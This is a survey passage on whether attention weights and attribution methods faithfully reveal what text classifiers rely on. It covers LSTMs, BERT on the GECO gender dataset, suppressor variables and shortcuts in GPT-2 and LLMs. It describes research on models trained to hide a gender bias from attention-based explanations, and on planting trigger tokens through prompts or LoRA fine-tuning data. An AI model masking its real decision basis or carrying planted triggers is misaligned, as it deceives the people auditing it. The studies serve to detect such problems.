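An LSTM can put most of its attention on words that say nothing about the label because each hidden state also contains information about other words. Take a simplified LSTM that reads from left to right and remembers only the last article. Its state is 1 after "the", −1 after "a" and 0 before any article. For "pours the hazy gold", the attention layer might produce these weights:

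| Token | Hidden state | Attention weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pours | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| hazy | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| gold | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The score is 0.95, and changing "the" to "a" makes it −0.95, so the article determines the label although it has only 5 per cent of the attention. Most of the article's influence reaches the output through the state at "gold". A gradient with respect to the article's embedding includes its effect through every later state. This fits the finding that, on an LSTM, gradient times input located a single marker in practically every text.

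Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, demonstrated this flow of information directly. They labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns and trained classifiers with a penalty on attention to those pronouns:

−λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the remaining attention on the pronouns was set to zero. A bidirectional LSTM still labelled over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, so it must have got the pronoun information through the hidden states of neighbouring words. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent for a model that applied attention directly to word embeddings and had no way to pass information between words.

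Even the embedding model still relied on the pronouns despite the penalty, before its weights were set to zero. The pronouns' vectors had become much longer, so they made a large contribution even when multiplied by a tiny weight. Attention weights can therefore mislead even when no information moves between words.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument had begun earlier in 2019 with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently for bidirectional LSTMs. On IMDB film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. In one negative review, the highest weight was on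 "waste", but they constructed another set of weights that highlighted "was" and left the output the same. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They suspected that the correlation was weak because any word in the text can influence the hidden states. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65, which supports this suspicion.

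Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, gave a further reason why shuffling attention weights has so little effect. If the hidden states all point in nearly the same direction, their weighted average is nearly the same whatever the weights. They measured the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean state, which is 1 when all the states point the same way. It was 0.69 for an LSTM trained on IMDB and 0.08 for random vectors. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention. Training with a penalty on similar states reduced the similarity on IMDB to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The resulting weights agreed better with gradients, but planted articles would be a stricter test.

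Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the constructed weights. An attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network. Choosing new weights by hand for each text can show that they barely change the final layer's output, but not that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

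For their own test, they trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's. The models succeeded, although their weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the ordinary LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The ordinary weights evidently contain information about which words matter.

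The article experiment avoids the objection about constructed weights, because Zhou and colleagues used the attention weights learned in training and copied their architecture closely from Wiegreffe and Pinter. It also limits the defence that several explanations can be valid. In an ordinary review, "waste" and "boring" may both be good reasons for a negative label, but the labels in the beer reviews are random, so only the articles can be reasons for them. The other words still got about 90 per cent of the attention.

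Wiegreffe and Pinter froze attention at equal weights and found that some classifiers performed almost as well; on IMDB, F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This may still apply to the beer task, since a bidirectional LSTM that carries the article's identity to every position may not need attention to solve it. Retraining with equal weights would settle that, but it wouldn't help a developer who has only the attention weights to go by.

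Pruthi and colleagues raised a different concern, that someone could deliberately hide a classifier's bias. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, on data in which most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. An ordinary bidirectional LSTM put 50.3 per cent of its attention on gendered words and was 96.4 per cent accurate. When training penalised attention on those words, it dropped to 0.08 per cent and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A classifier that never saw the gendered words was only 93.3 per cent accurate. Three graduate students who saw the words highlighted by the ordinary classifier's attention judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of its predictions, but the figure fell to zero with the manipulated highlights. They rated the manipulated explanations almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of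 4 against 3.00.

Their untouched models are also the best evidence in attention's favour. When pronouns alone determined the label, the ordinary LSTM put 96.8 per cent of its attention on gendered words, which made up 7.6 per cent of the text. It's unclear why the results for articles were so different, since both experiments used a bidirectional LSTM and a common short word that determined the label. Chance in training may be part of the reason, since one beer classifier did attend to the right articles. Zhou and colleagues say their results settle the debate, at least for the modified dataset. The results show that a low weight doesn't prove a classifier ignores a word, but they don't show how often attention fails on other data.

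In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova asked why a developer would use attention to find out which input words mattered. Attribution methods address this goal directly and usually follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one point in that computation, after information from different words has already mixed. Attention is easy to extract, but so is a gradient, which takes about one line of code. They allowed that attention may suit other users and goals.

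Some defenders of attention have since narrowed their claim to the hidden states. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that attention correlates better with the importance of these states than with that of the input words. But *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) erased states and found attention to be only a noisy guide to their importance. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) justifies using attention when the aim is to reflect the model's architecture, and builds Shapley values from the weights. However, a developer looking for a shortcut needs to know which words the model relies on, and a correct account of the states would still point to "gold" instead of "the".

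In transformers, the mixing happens in every layer. The way an analyst combines BERT's attention heads can also change the answer completely. In the surgeon task, the heads gave gendered words 13.9 per cent of their attention on average, while the head with the most gave them 99.7 per cent. Attention rollout, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard remedies, tries to trace the mixing by multiplying the layers' attention matrices:

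Ã = Π_l (A^(l) + I) / 2

A^(l) holds the attention weights of layer l, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. Rollout still leaves out everything the network does to the vectors between attention steps.

People still use attention to explain classifiers. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences that receive the most attention. The paper cites both sides of the dispute and checks the highlights by removing those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. For large language models, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, "not a direct indicator of information use".

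### Rationale models

Jain and Wallace suggested models that select a few words, since the design then guarantees that those words are responsible for the output. In these rationale models, a selector processes the whole text and marks some words, and a classifier receives only the marked ones. Unlike the gradient or LIME, this method cannot explain an existing classifier; the developer has to build the classifier this way from the start.

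Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice, so ordinary gradient training does not work directly. Zhou and colleagues tested two solutions. One, from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), uses reinforcement learning: it samples selections at random and makes those that lead to good predictions more likely. The other, from Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), replaces the hard choice with a continuous approximation. In their original form, both models favour short rationales made of adjacent words. Articles are scattered, so Zhou and colleagues dropped the preference for adjacent words, and they replaced the length penalty with one that holds the selected share of words near a target:

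λ |selected words / all words − target|

In the test where every article matters, the target share of words to select ranged from 7 to 15 per cent. Articles make up 7.9 per cent of the words, which limits the best possible score. At 7 per cent, a perfect selector would choose only articles and find about 89 per cent of them. At 15 per cent, it would find them all, but articles could make up only about 53 per cent of its selection. The models came close to these limits, except that at the lowest target the continuous model tended to select the first few words of each review, along with some articles.

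This is far better than attention did on the same task. The two results are not directly comparable, because the length target was close to the true share of articles, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not know what target to set.

The models did worse when only half of the articles carried the label. They selected almost nothing but articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed informative ones. The reinforcement-learning model was worse, and its precision fell well below the best possible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the known difficulty of this kind of training may be responsible. The training rewards a selection as a whole, so an uninformative article gets the same credit as an informative one chosen with it. The objective also doesn't penalize uninformative articles once the selection is the right length and contains the information the classifier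 needs.

Zhou and colleagues consider highlighting a useless article more misleading than highlighting an unrelated word, because it suggests a wrong rule. Someone who sees articles highlighted throughout a review would conclude that they all matter, when the classifier's output depends only on those in one half of the review.

The guarantee behind rationale models has another gap, because the selector receives the whole text and could encode the label in its choice of words. For instance, it could pass on a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The classifier would then depend on the punctuation, but the highlighted comma would not show what in the review caused the selector to choose it. Zhou and colleagues did not find this in their experiments. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in attention,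 where the pattern of weights can carry information that later layers use.

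## Gendered words as ground truth in a fine-tuned BERT

Before an experiment begins, BERT has never seen "#0" and has few associations with "the", but it has seen words such as "she" and "aunt" many times in pretraining, often in stereotyped contexts. Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2024) tested in *GECOBench* whether such associations distort attribution scores. They built a dataset, GECO, that labels each sentence by the gender of the people in it, with only gendered words differing between the classes.

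Gendered words are the intended signal in this task, so a classifier that labels a sentence "female" because of "she" is doing what it was trained to do. The test is still relevant to shortcuts because attribution methods work the same way whatever the classifier is for, and only its purpose makes a cue legitimate or not. If a method can't find "she" here, there is little reason to trust it on a hiring classifier, where "she" would be a shortcut.

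### Two versions of every sentence

The sentences come from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Wilming and colleagues kept those of at most 30 tokens with a human subject and a main verb in the third person singular. They tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4, but it was inconsistent about names and subjects, so people did the work by hand. The result was 1,610 sentences, each with a male and a female version, in two datasets:

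| Dataset | Female version | Male version | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | She touches the heart of her Aunt Eleanor | He touches the heart of his Aunt Eleanor | she/he, her/his |
| All gendered words | She touches the heart of her Aunt Eleanor | He touches the heart of his Uncle Zachary | she/he, her/his, Aunt/Uncle, Eleanor/Zachary |

The ground truth is the words that differ between the two versions of a sentence. Every other word occurs once under each label, so it doesn't predict the label by itself. The subject-only dataset is harder because the classifier has to distinguish the subject from other gendered words, such as "Aunt Eleanor", that are irrelevant to the label.

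A journal version, *GECOBench* (2026), adds a non-binary form of each sentence ("They touch the heart of …"), bringing each dataset to 4,830 sentences. This seems to introduce a flaw, because every source sentence has a singular verb, so "touch" instead of "touches" is enough to identify the non-binary class. The article describes the altered pronouns as the only words associated with the label. If the ground truth leaves out the verbs, a method that correctly credits "touch" scores lower.

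### Training regimes, methods and measure

Wilming and colleagues trained BERT in four ways, with five random seeds for each. In the first, they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new classification layer. In the second and third, they also trained the embeddings, starting from either the pretrained values or random ones, and kept the attention layers frozen. In the fourth, they fine-tuned everything. For comparison, they trained a small network with a single attention layer on GECO without pretraining.

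The study compared eight attribution methods. Five were the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. The sixth, Gradient SHAP, approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between the input and a baseline. The seventh, DeepLift, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. The eighth, guided backpropagation, computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the backward pass.

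The measure, which they call mass accuracy, is the attribution share of the gendered words. If Sᵢⱼ is the attribution to component i of token j's embedding, the token's normalised score is

sⱼ = |Σᵢ Sᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |Σᵢ Sᵢₖ|

and mass accuracy is the sum of these scores over the ground-truth words. A sentence with two ground-truth words and scores of (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1), the first two belonging to those words, gets 0.9. The second gendered word costs nothing although its score is zero. That is deliberate, because a classifier may need only one of the two.

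### Scores by method

Integrated gradients did best on BERT in every training regime and on both datasets, with LIME and Gradient SHAP close behind. On the subject-only data, most methods stayed below 0.25, and the five methods other than these three often did little or no better than random scores. With all the gendered words changed, many results rose above 0.25. None matched a simple baseline that scores each word by its covariance with the label.

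Part of the difference between the datasets comes from their different proportions of ground-truth words. Random scores give an expected share equal to that proportion, which for the sentence about Aunt Eleanor is 2/8 in one dataset and 4/8 in the other. A share of 0.3 could therefore be modestly better than chance or worse than chance, depending on the sentence.

The ranking of methods looks like a reversal of the planted-marker results, where the gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT and integrated gradients were unreliable. Much of the reversal may come from the measure. Captum, the software library that Wilming and colleagues used, takes absolute values in its plain-gradient method by default, so those scores should be L1 norms, which are seldom near zero for any word. If "she" has a norm of 3 in a 20-word sentence and the other 19 words have norms of 1, "she" ranks first, but its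 share is only 3/22, or 0.14. If another method gives "kitchen" 5, "she" 4 and every other word zero, it ranks the wrong word first, but the share for "she" is 4/9, or 0.44. The measure also ignores the sign of a word's total score, so it doesn't penalize a method for giving a decisive word the wrong sign, which would have put that word at the bottom of the ranking in the marker experiments.

### The effect of pretraining

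The table gives results from the 2024 version. The prediction difference is the average gap between the probabilities a classifier assigns to the correct label for the male and female versions of a sentence. The last column ranks the classifiers by attribution share across the methods.

| Classifier | Accuracy, subject only (%) | Accuracy, all words (%) | Prediction difference, all words (%) | Order by attribution share |
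|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification layer only | 89.7 | 99.2 | 1.78 | joint lowest |
| BERT, new embeddings | 86.3 | 98.7 | 1.60 | third |
| BERT, fine-tuned embeddings | 86.6 | 98.0 | 1.07 | second |
| BERT, everything fine-tuned | 98.1 | 99.4 | 0.17 | joint lowest |
| One attention layer, no pretraining | 77.7 | 95.7 | 0.81 | highest |

Attributions fell more heavily on the gendered words when training changed the embeddings but not the attention layers. On the all-words data, accuracy changed little when this happened. Wilming and colleagues conclude that pretrained embeddings carry gender associations that affect the attribution scores. The journal version of *GECOBench* reports the same pattern relative to an untouched BERT, which was only 65.2 per cent accurate on the all-words data and 56.6 per cent on the subject-only data.

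Wilming and colleagues compared the scores of matching words, such as "he" and "she" in the two versions of one sentence. The differences were statistically significant for most methods and training regimes, which is further evidence that the scores are not neutral between the sexes.

The fully fine-tuned BERT doesn't fit their explanation well. Its embeddings could also change, and its small prediction difference suggests the least gender bias of the five, yet its attributions were as poor as those of the frozen network. (The difference can also be small because a classifier is very confident, with probabilities all close to 1.) The learning rates may explain the result. Full fine-tuning used 0.000005, while fine-tuning the embeddings alone used 0.01, 2,000 times as large, so the embeddings probably changed far less when everything was trainable.

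That suggests an explanation other than bias. If the attention layers are frozen, the classifier has to learn much of the task in its word vectors. The vectors for "he" and "she" may then move far apart, and methods that multiply by the embedding would assign those words higher attribution. The scores would improve for this reason whether or not the network had lost any stereotypes.

The comparison with the small network has a similar problem, because the small network differs from BERT in architecture as well as in pretraining. Gradient times input was the best method on the small network but did poorly on BERT, much like the split between LSTMs and BERT on planted markers. Layer normalisation could again be the cause, since the small network's description doesn't mention any. But if so, integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline should also fail on BERT, unless the calculation starts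 from the word embeddings alone. Training a full-sized BERT from random weights on GECO would separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, if 2,576 training sentences were enough.

### Wrong scores or a biased classifier?

If a method gives "kitchen" a high score in a sentence labelled "female", the method may be wrong, or the classifier may really treat "kitchen" as evidence of a woman. GECO counts both as errors because its ground truth comes from the data, not the classifier. The difference matters to a developer, since in the second case the method has found a real bias. The journal version of *GECOBench* acknowledges that developers cannot tell from the scores which case they have. In one example sentence, gradient times input favoured "she" for the BERT with new embeddings and "Bella" for the fully fine-tuned one, and either result could accurately describe its classifier.

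The paired sentences show that the classifiers rely on the gendered words. A classifier that ignored them would give both versions of a sentence the same label and be right exactly half the time. A classifier with accuracy p must label both versions correctly in at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the pairs, and in those pairs changing the gendered words changes the prediction. This minimum is 98.8 per cent for the fully fine-tuned BERT on the all-words data and 79.4 per cent for the frozen one on the subject-only data.

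This is nearly as strong as the behavioural check that Bastings and colleagues ran on their synthetic test sets, though neither check can establish that the other words have no effect. The two tests differ in strictness, since a method can rank the marker first and still give other words some credit, whereas an attribution share of 1 allows them none.

The same pairs could show how much the other words matter. A classifier's raw score for "female" might be +5 on the female version of a sentence and −3 on the male version. If the score is a sum of contributions, and the gendered words shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions, they contribute +4 in the female version and −4 in the male version, while the rest of the sentence contributes +1 in both. The correct share for the gendered words in the female version is then 80 per cent. A method that reported 100 per cent would be less faithful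 than one that reported 80, but GECO's measure would score it higher. Deleting "kitchen" from both versions would show whether the +1 came from that word.

### Suppressor variables

A word that is unrelated to the label can also improve a classifier's predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with blood pressure. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for age. Age is then a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction without predicting the disease on its own.

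Their simplest formal case has two inputs, with X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is independent of it. Adding the inputs recovers the label exactly. If Y and X₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

| Label Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | Output X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

X₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. X₁ alone gives 75 per cent accuracy, because a value of 0 could mean either label, and the two together give 100 per cent. Both weights are 1, so the inputs are equally important by gradient. Under gradient times input, each input's score is its own value, so X₂ gets all the credit in the first and last rows. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, as do SHAP and LIME (without a penalty) if zeros stand for missing inputs. *Theoretical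 Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses this problem for several popular methods.

Deletion tests do not expose this. Setting X₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, so a method that assigns importance to X₂ looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues object that people will read the importance score as a sign that X₂ is informative about the label. In a hiring model, a high score for sex might mean that the model favours one sex, or that it is removing the influence of sex from some other input. They propose that, at minimum, a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically related to the label, which they call the statistical association property. GECO's ground truth follows this rule.

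"Aunt" could be a suppressor in the subject-only data, where it is equally common under both labels. If the frozen layers of BERT encode both how feminine the whole sentence is and the gender of the other characters, the classifier could subtract the second from the first to get the gender of the subject. "Aunt" would then push the prediction towards "male". Wilming and colleagues name suppressors as one possible reason for the low scores but don't identify any.

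Someone looking for shortcuts has good reason to want suppressors in the ranking. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its relation to the target, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it is related to the target. Debugging mostly requires knowing what influences the decision. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, and that most attribution methods aim at this. A model that relies on a suppressor can also break when the data changes. If X₂ stopped affecting X₁ in the example, X₁ would equal the label, but the old model would still add X₂. Its output would be 0 in half the cases, and with guesses on those its accuracy would fall to 75 per cent.

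The association requirement would even rule out the right answer for planted word pairs. Every text with the ordered-pair shortcut contains both #0 and #1, so the presence of either token is unrelated to the label on the balanced film reviews, and a method that met the requirement would have to give both tokens zero attribution. The journal version of *GECOBench* lists this kind of interaction as a limitation of its criterion.

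The covariance baseline that beat every attribution method on BERT meets the association requirement by scoring X₁ at 1 and X₂ at 0. It has a more basic drawback for debugging, though, because it uses only the texts and their labels. Its scores would be the same whether a classifier had learned a shortcut or ignored it.

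## Actor names and trigger words in large language models

The experiments so far mostly used LSTMs, BERT and BERT's relatives as classifiers. Most current language models are decoders, in which each position in a text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Developers turn a decoder into a classifier by fine-tuning it on labelled texts or putting a few labelled examples in its prompt, and either method can introduce a shortcut. There is less evidence on how well attribution methods find shortcuts in decoders than in BERT, and the most detailed studies used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

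### Planting actors' names

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses actors' names in film reviews as a cue for GPT-2. In its dataset, ActorCorr, the researchers control how strongly a name predicts the review's label. Names are a more natural cue than an invented marker because they normally appear in film reviews, and a classifier trained on ordinary reviews could learn to rely on one by accident.

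Misleading actor names reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The models therefore relied on the names, but less than the classifiers in the marker experiments relied on the marker, which they followed in more than 99 per cent of texts. In many reviews the words of praise or criticism must still have outweighed the name, so an attribution method that ranks the name second in those reviews is not necessarily wrong.

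### From attention heads to tokens

To find out where in the network a name takes effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. The general technique works like this:

1. Run the model on two versions of a text that differ only in the cue, and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run the first version again, but replace one head's output with the stored output from the second version, and let the change travel only along a chosen path, such as the direct one to the final score.
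3. Record how far the gap between the two label scores moves. A large shift means that the head carries part of the cue's effect.

This led them to particular heads, which they call Label Heads, that focus on the names and push the classifier towards a label. In a decoder, the vector at a name's position cannot contain anything about the words that follow, so a label that a head draws from that vector does not take the later part of the review into account.

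Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) traces these early decisions back to tokens. It can do so because a head's output is a sum with one term per token. Apart from the final normalisation, token j's share of the push towards "positive" is

score(j) = Σₕ aₕⱼ (Wₕxₕⱼ) · u

Here h runs over the Label Heads, aₕⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives to token j from the final position, and xₕⱼ is the vector the head receives from that token. The matrix Wₕ converts this vector into the head's output, and u is the direction that raises the positive score relative to the negative one. In an invented review, one head might produce these numbers for an actor called Bell whose name goes with positive labels:

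| Token | Attention weight | Push per unit of attention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| stars | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| dull | 0.15 | −3.0 | −0.45 |
| film | 0.20 | −0.1 | −0.02 |

The attention weights alone would rank "stars" first. Multiplying each weight by what the head takes from that token ranks "Bell" first and also gives every token a positive or negative sign.

This fixes one weakness of attention weights but leaves another. By the time a late head acts, the vector at "stars" may contain information about "Bell", just as the LSTM in the beer-review experiment carried the article's identity forward to later words. HTA would then assign the score to "stars" instead of "Bell". It also does not count any influence that bypasses the chosen heads.

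### Detection, and switching the heads off

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* compares HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen non-shortcut, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HTA did about as well as LIME, and both beat integrated gradients. Cohen's d measures the distance between the two groups of scores:

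d = (mean for shortcuts − mean for the rest) / pooled standard deviation

HTA did best on this measure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two results together mean that HTA and LIME ranked the tokens about equally well, but HTA left a wider gap in the scores, which makes it easier to choose an alarm threshold.

AUROC is a more lenient measure than the precision reported for BERT and LSTMs. In a 240-token review with one shortcut token, an AUROC of 0.99 still allows about two ordinary tokens to rank above the shortcut. Only the order of the methods can be compared, and LIME also beat integrated gradients on BERT. The comparison on large language models did not include the gradient norm, which was the best method on BERT.

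Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the attention heads associated with the shortcut. The loss of accuracy shrank from 30 points to 6, so about four-fifths of it had depended on those heads. This is better evidence than a high attribution score for an actor's name, because it shows how the predictions change when the supposed cause is removed.

A shortcut that nobody planted can behave similarly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines open-weight models that complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models respond to the "not", but other attention modules outweigh its effect. Switching off some of these modules largely restored the correct preference, and the study traces the bias to pretraining.

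Unlike LIME, HTA requires someone to locate the heads first. Path patching, the method for locating them, needs pairs of texts that differ in the cue. These pairs are easy to make when the cue is a planted name.

### Trigger words in prompts

A decoder can also pick up a shortcut without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put labelled examples in a prompt, added a trigger to those with one label, and then tested the model on texts that had the other label but contained the trigger. With four examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Meta's OPT-13B on SST2 fell from 96.0 per cent to 75.4 with a trigger word and to 62.3 with a neutral sentence. The 2.7-billion-parameter version lost less than one point with the trigger word.

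Tang and colleagues tested whether they could detect the trigger by masking words in the prompt and measuring the change in performance, an approach based on LIME. The trigger "water" stood out in their examples, and its average score was high on the misleading test texts. They call this score "attention", although it seems to come from masking rather than the model's attention weights. The result is encouraging, but they did not test other methods or report how often the trigger ranked first.

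When a language model learns a shortcut from labelled examples in its prompt, an attribution method can identify those examples because they are part of the input. It cannot do this for a fine-tuned classifier, because it scores only the text being classified and not the training data.

They also bring back the problem of redundancy. In a test with eight examples, a trigger in one example did more damage than a trigger in four. If one occurrence is enough, masking the triggers one at a time would reveal little.

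### SHAP scores as the cue weakens

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted a cue and varied its strength. They removed the word "honestly" from restaurant and business reviews on Yelp and put it back with a probability that depended on the star rating. At full strength, the probabilities were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent for one to five stars. To weaken the cue, they multiplied all the probabilities by a factor λ below 1.

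The researchers ran SHAP on a BERT classifier and averaged the scores over 100 test reviews. At full strength, "honestly" scored 1.579 in favour of the top rating, while other tokens averaged −0.007. In a weaker setting, the word's score fell to 0.533. A version of BERT that they had retrained to resist shortcuts showed almost the same pattern, with the word's score falling from 1.514 to 0.448.

The SHAP score for "honestly" should fall as λ decreases, because SHAP compares the word's presence with its absence, and its absence becomes less informative. Its presence remains equally informative. If all ratings are equally common, 40 per cent of the reviews that contain "honestly" have five stars, whatever the value of λ. Among reviews without it, the share with five stars is 0 per cent when λ is 1, about 7 per cent when λ is 0.8 and about 11 per cent when λ is 0.6.

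That can't be the whole explanation, though, because "honestly" never appears in one-star reviews at any strength, yet its score against that rating also shrank, from −0.851 to −0.231. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on the word less, and the SHAP scores reflected this. This is consistent with behavioural tests, where the performance gap between ordinary test texts and texts with the cue reversed narrowed in most cases as λ fell.

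The scores are less reliable when the cues differ. Two other cues followed the same scheme. One replaced the single word with 15 expressions, such as "frankly speaking". The other was an opening sentence that named either a country (more often with high ratings) or a city.

| Cue, at full strength | SHAP score for the top rating | BERT's loss of accuracy when the cue is reversed (points) |
|---|---|---|
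| "honestly" | 1.579 | 27.0 |
| 15 similar expressions | 0.332 | 18.7 |
| Country name | 0.193 | 26.9 |
| City name | −0.111 | 26.9 (same cue) |

"Honestly" and the place names did the same damage, but the average SHAP score of a country name was only about an eighth of the score for "honestly". This may be partly because a long name's score is split among several tokens, and because a country name replaces a city name, whereas "honestly" replaces nothing. Even so, the country and city scores differ by only 0.304. A developer who ranked these cues by SHAP score would have treated the place names as a minor problem.

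The same study did not run SHAP on the Llama models, so their results don't test whether SHAP recovers the cue, but their uneven behaviour is a reason for caution. Reversing the "honestly" cue on Yelp lowered the F1 score by 0.042 for Llama 2 7B, 0.562 for Llama 2 13B and 0.099 for Llama 3 8B. The study does not mark the largest drop as statistically significant, so results probably varied a great deal between training runs.

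### One token in the fine-tuning data

Some planted cues almost completely determine a model's predictions. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They tied a single date to one class, then tested the model on 25,000 texts that all contained a date.

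| Model | Texts assigned to class 0 | Texts assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Token tied to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Token tied to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The token decided about 98 per cent of predictions whichever class it was tied to. This is the kind of behavioural proof that an attribution test needs, but Mateos Salles and colleagues did not go on to rank the tokens. They looked for a trace in the attention weights instead, using their entropy:

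H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

Entropy is low when attention concentrates on a few tokens. One suggested rule is to investigate a dataset if the entropy for one class stays below 95 per cent of that for the other.

The demonstration used the smallest model in the study, which has 22 million parameters. In one example, a text with several planted dates had an attention entropy of 6.90, and a text from the other class had 7.60. A difference in text length could produce the same gap, because attention spread evenly over 119 tokens has an entropy of about 6.9 bits, and over 194 tokens about 7.6 bits. A fair check would compare texts of equal length. The general doubts about attention as an explanation also apply.

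Planting more tokens affected some models much more than others. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was less than one point more accurate on IMDB reviews with the cue than on reviews without it, while the gap for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was 12.3 points. Tests of attribution methods on large models therefore need to confirm that each model relies on the planted token, since a low score for the token may be correct if the model doesn't rely on it.

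Some shortcuts are not confined to a single token. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) reports an experiment that tied capitalisation to sentiment in SST2. With the cue at 99 per cent strength, accuracy on clean text fell from 93.2 to 49.0 per cent for a Llama model and from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent for Google's Gemma. The researchers examined the models' internal representations rather than token scores. It is hard to say what a correct ranking of tokens would be when the cue is a property of the whole text.

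### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features instead of its input words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to a middle layer of the smallest GPT-2 model.

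They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of SST2 sentences from the features, and explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. As a check, they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

The methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. On the nonlinear probe, rank correlations between methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the effects ranged from 0.20 to 0.28, and with the direction of the effects from −0.16 to −0.03. All three methods rely on similar comparisons with a background of training sentences, so they can easily share an error. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

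The methods are only part of the reason for the poor match. The scores explain the predictions of a probe, which was right about three-quarters of the time, while the effects are on GPT-2. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe could therefore miss what influences GPT-2.

In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences so that they knew the source of the change. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. A good method should give high scores to the features whose activity changed.

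| Edit | GPT-2's preference moved the right way | SHAP on the sentence (AUROC) | Scores averaged over many sentences (AUROC) | Probe weights (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deletion | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The methods detected inserted sentiment fairly well but detected deleted sentiment barely better than chance, although deletions affected GPT-2's preference slightly more often than insertions did. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too small to detect.

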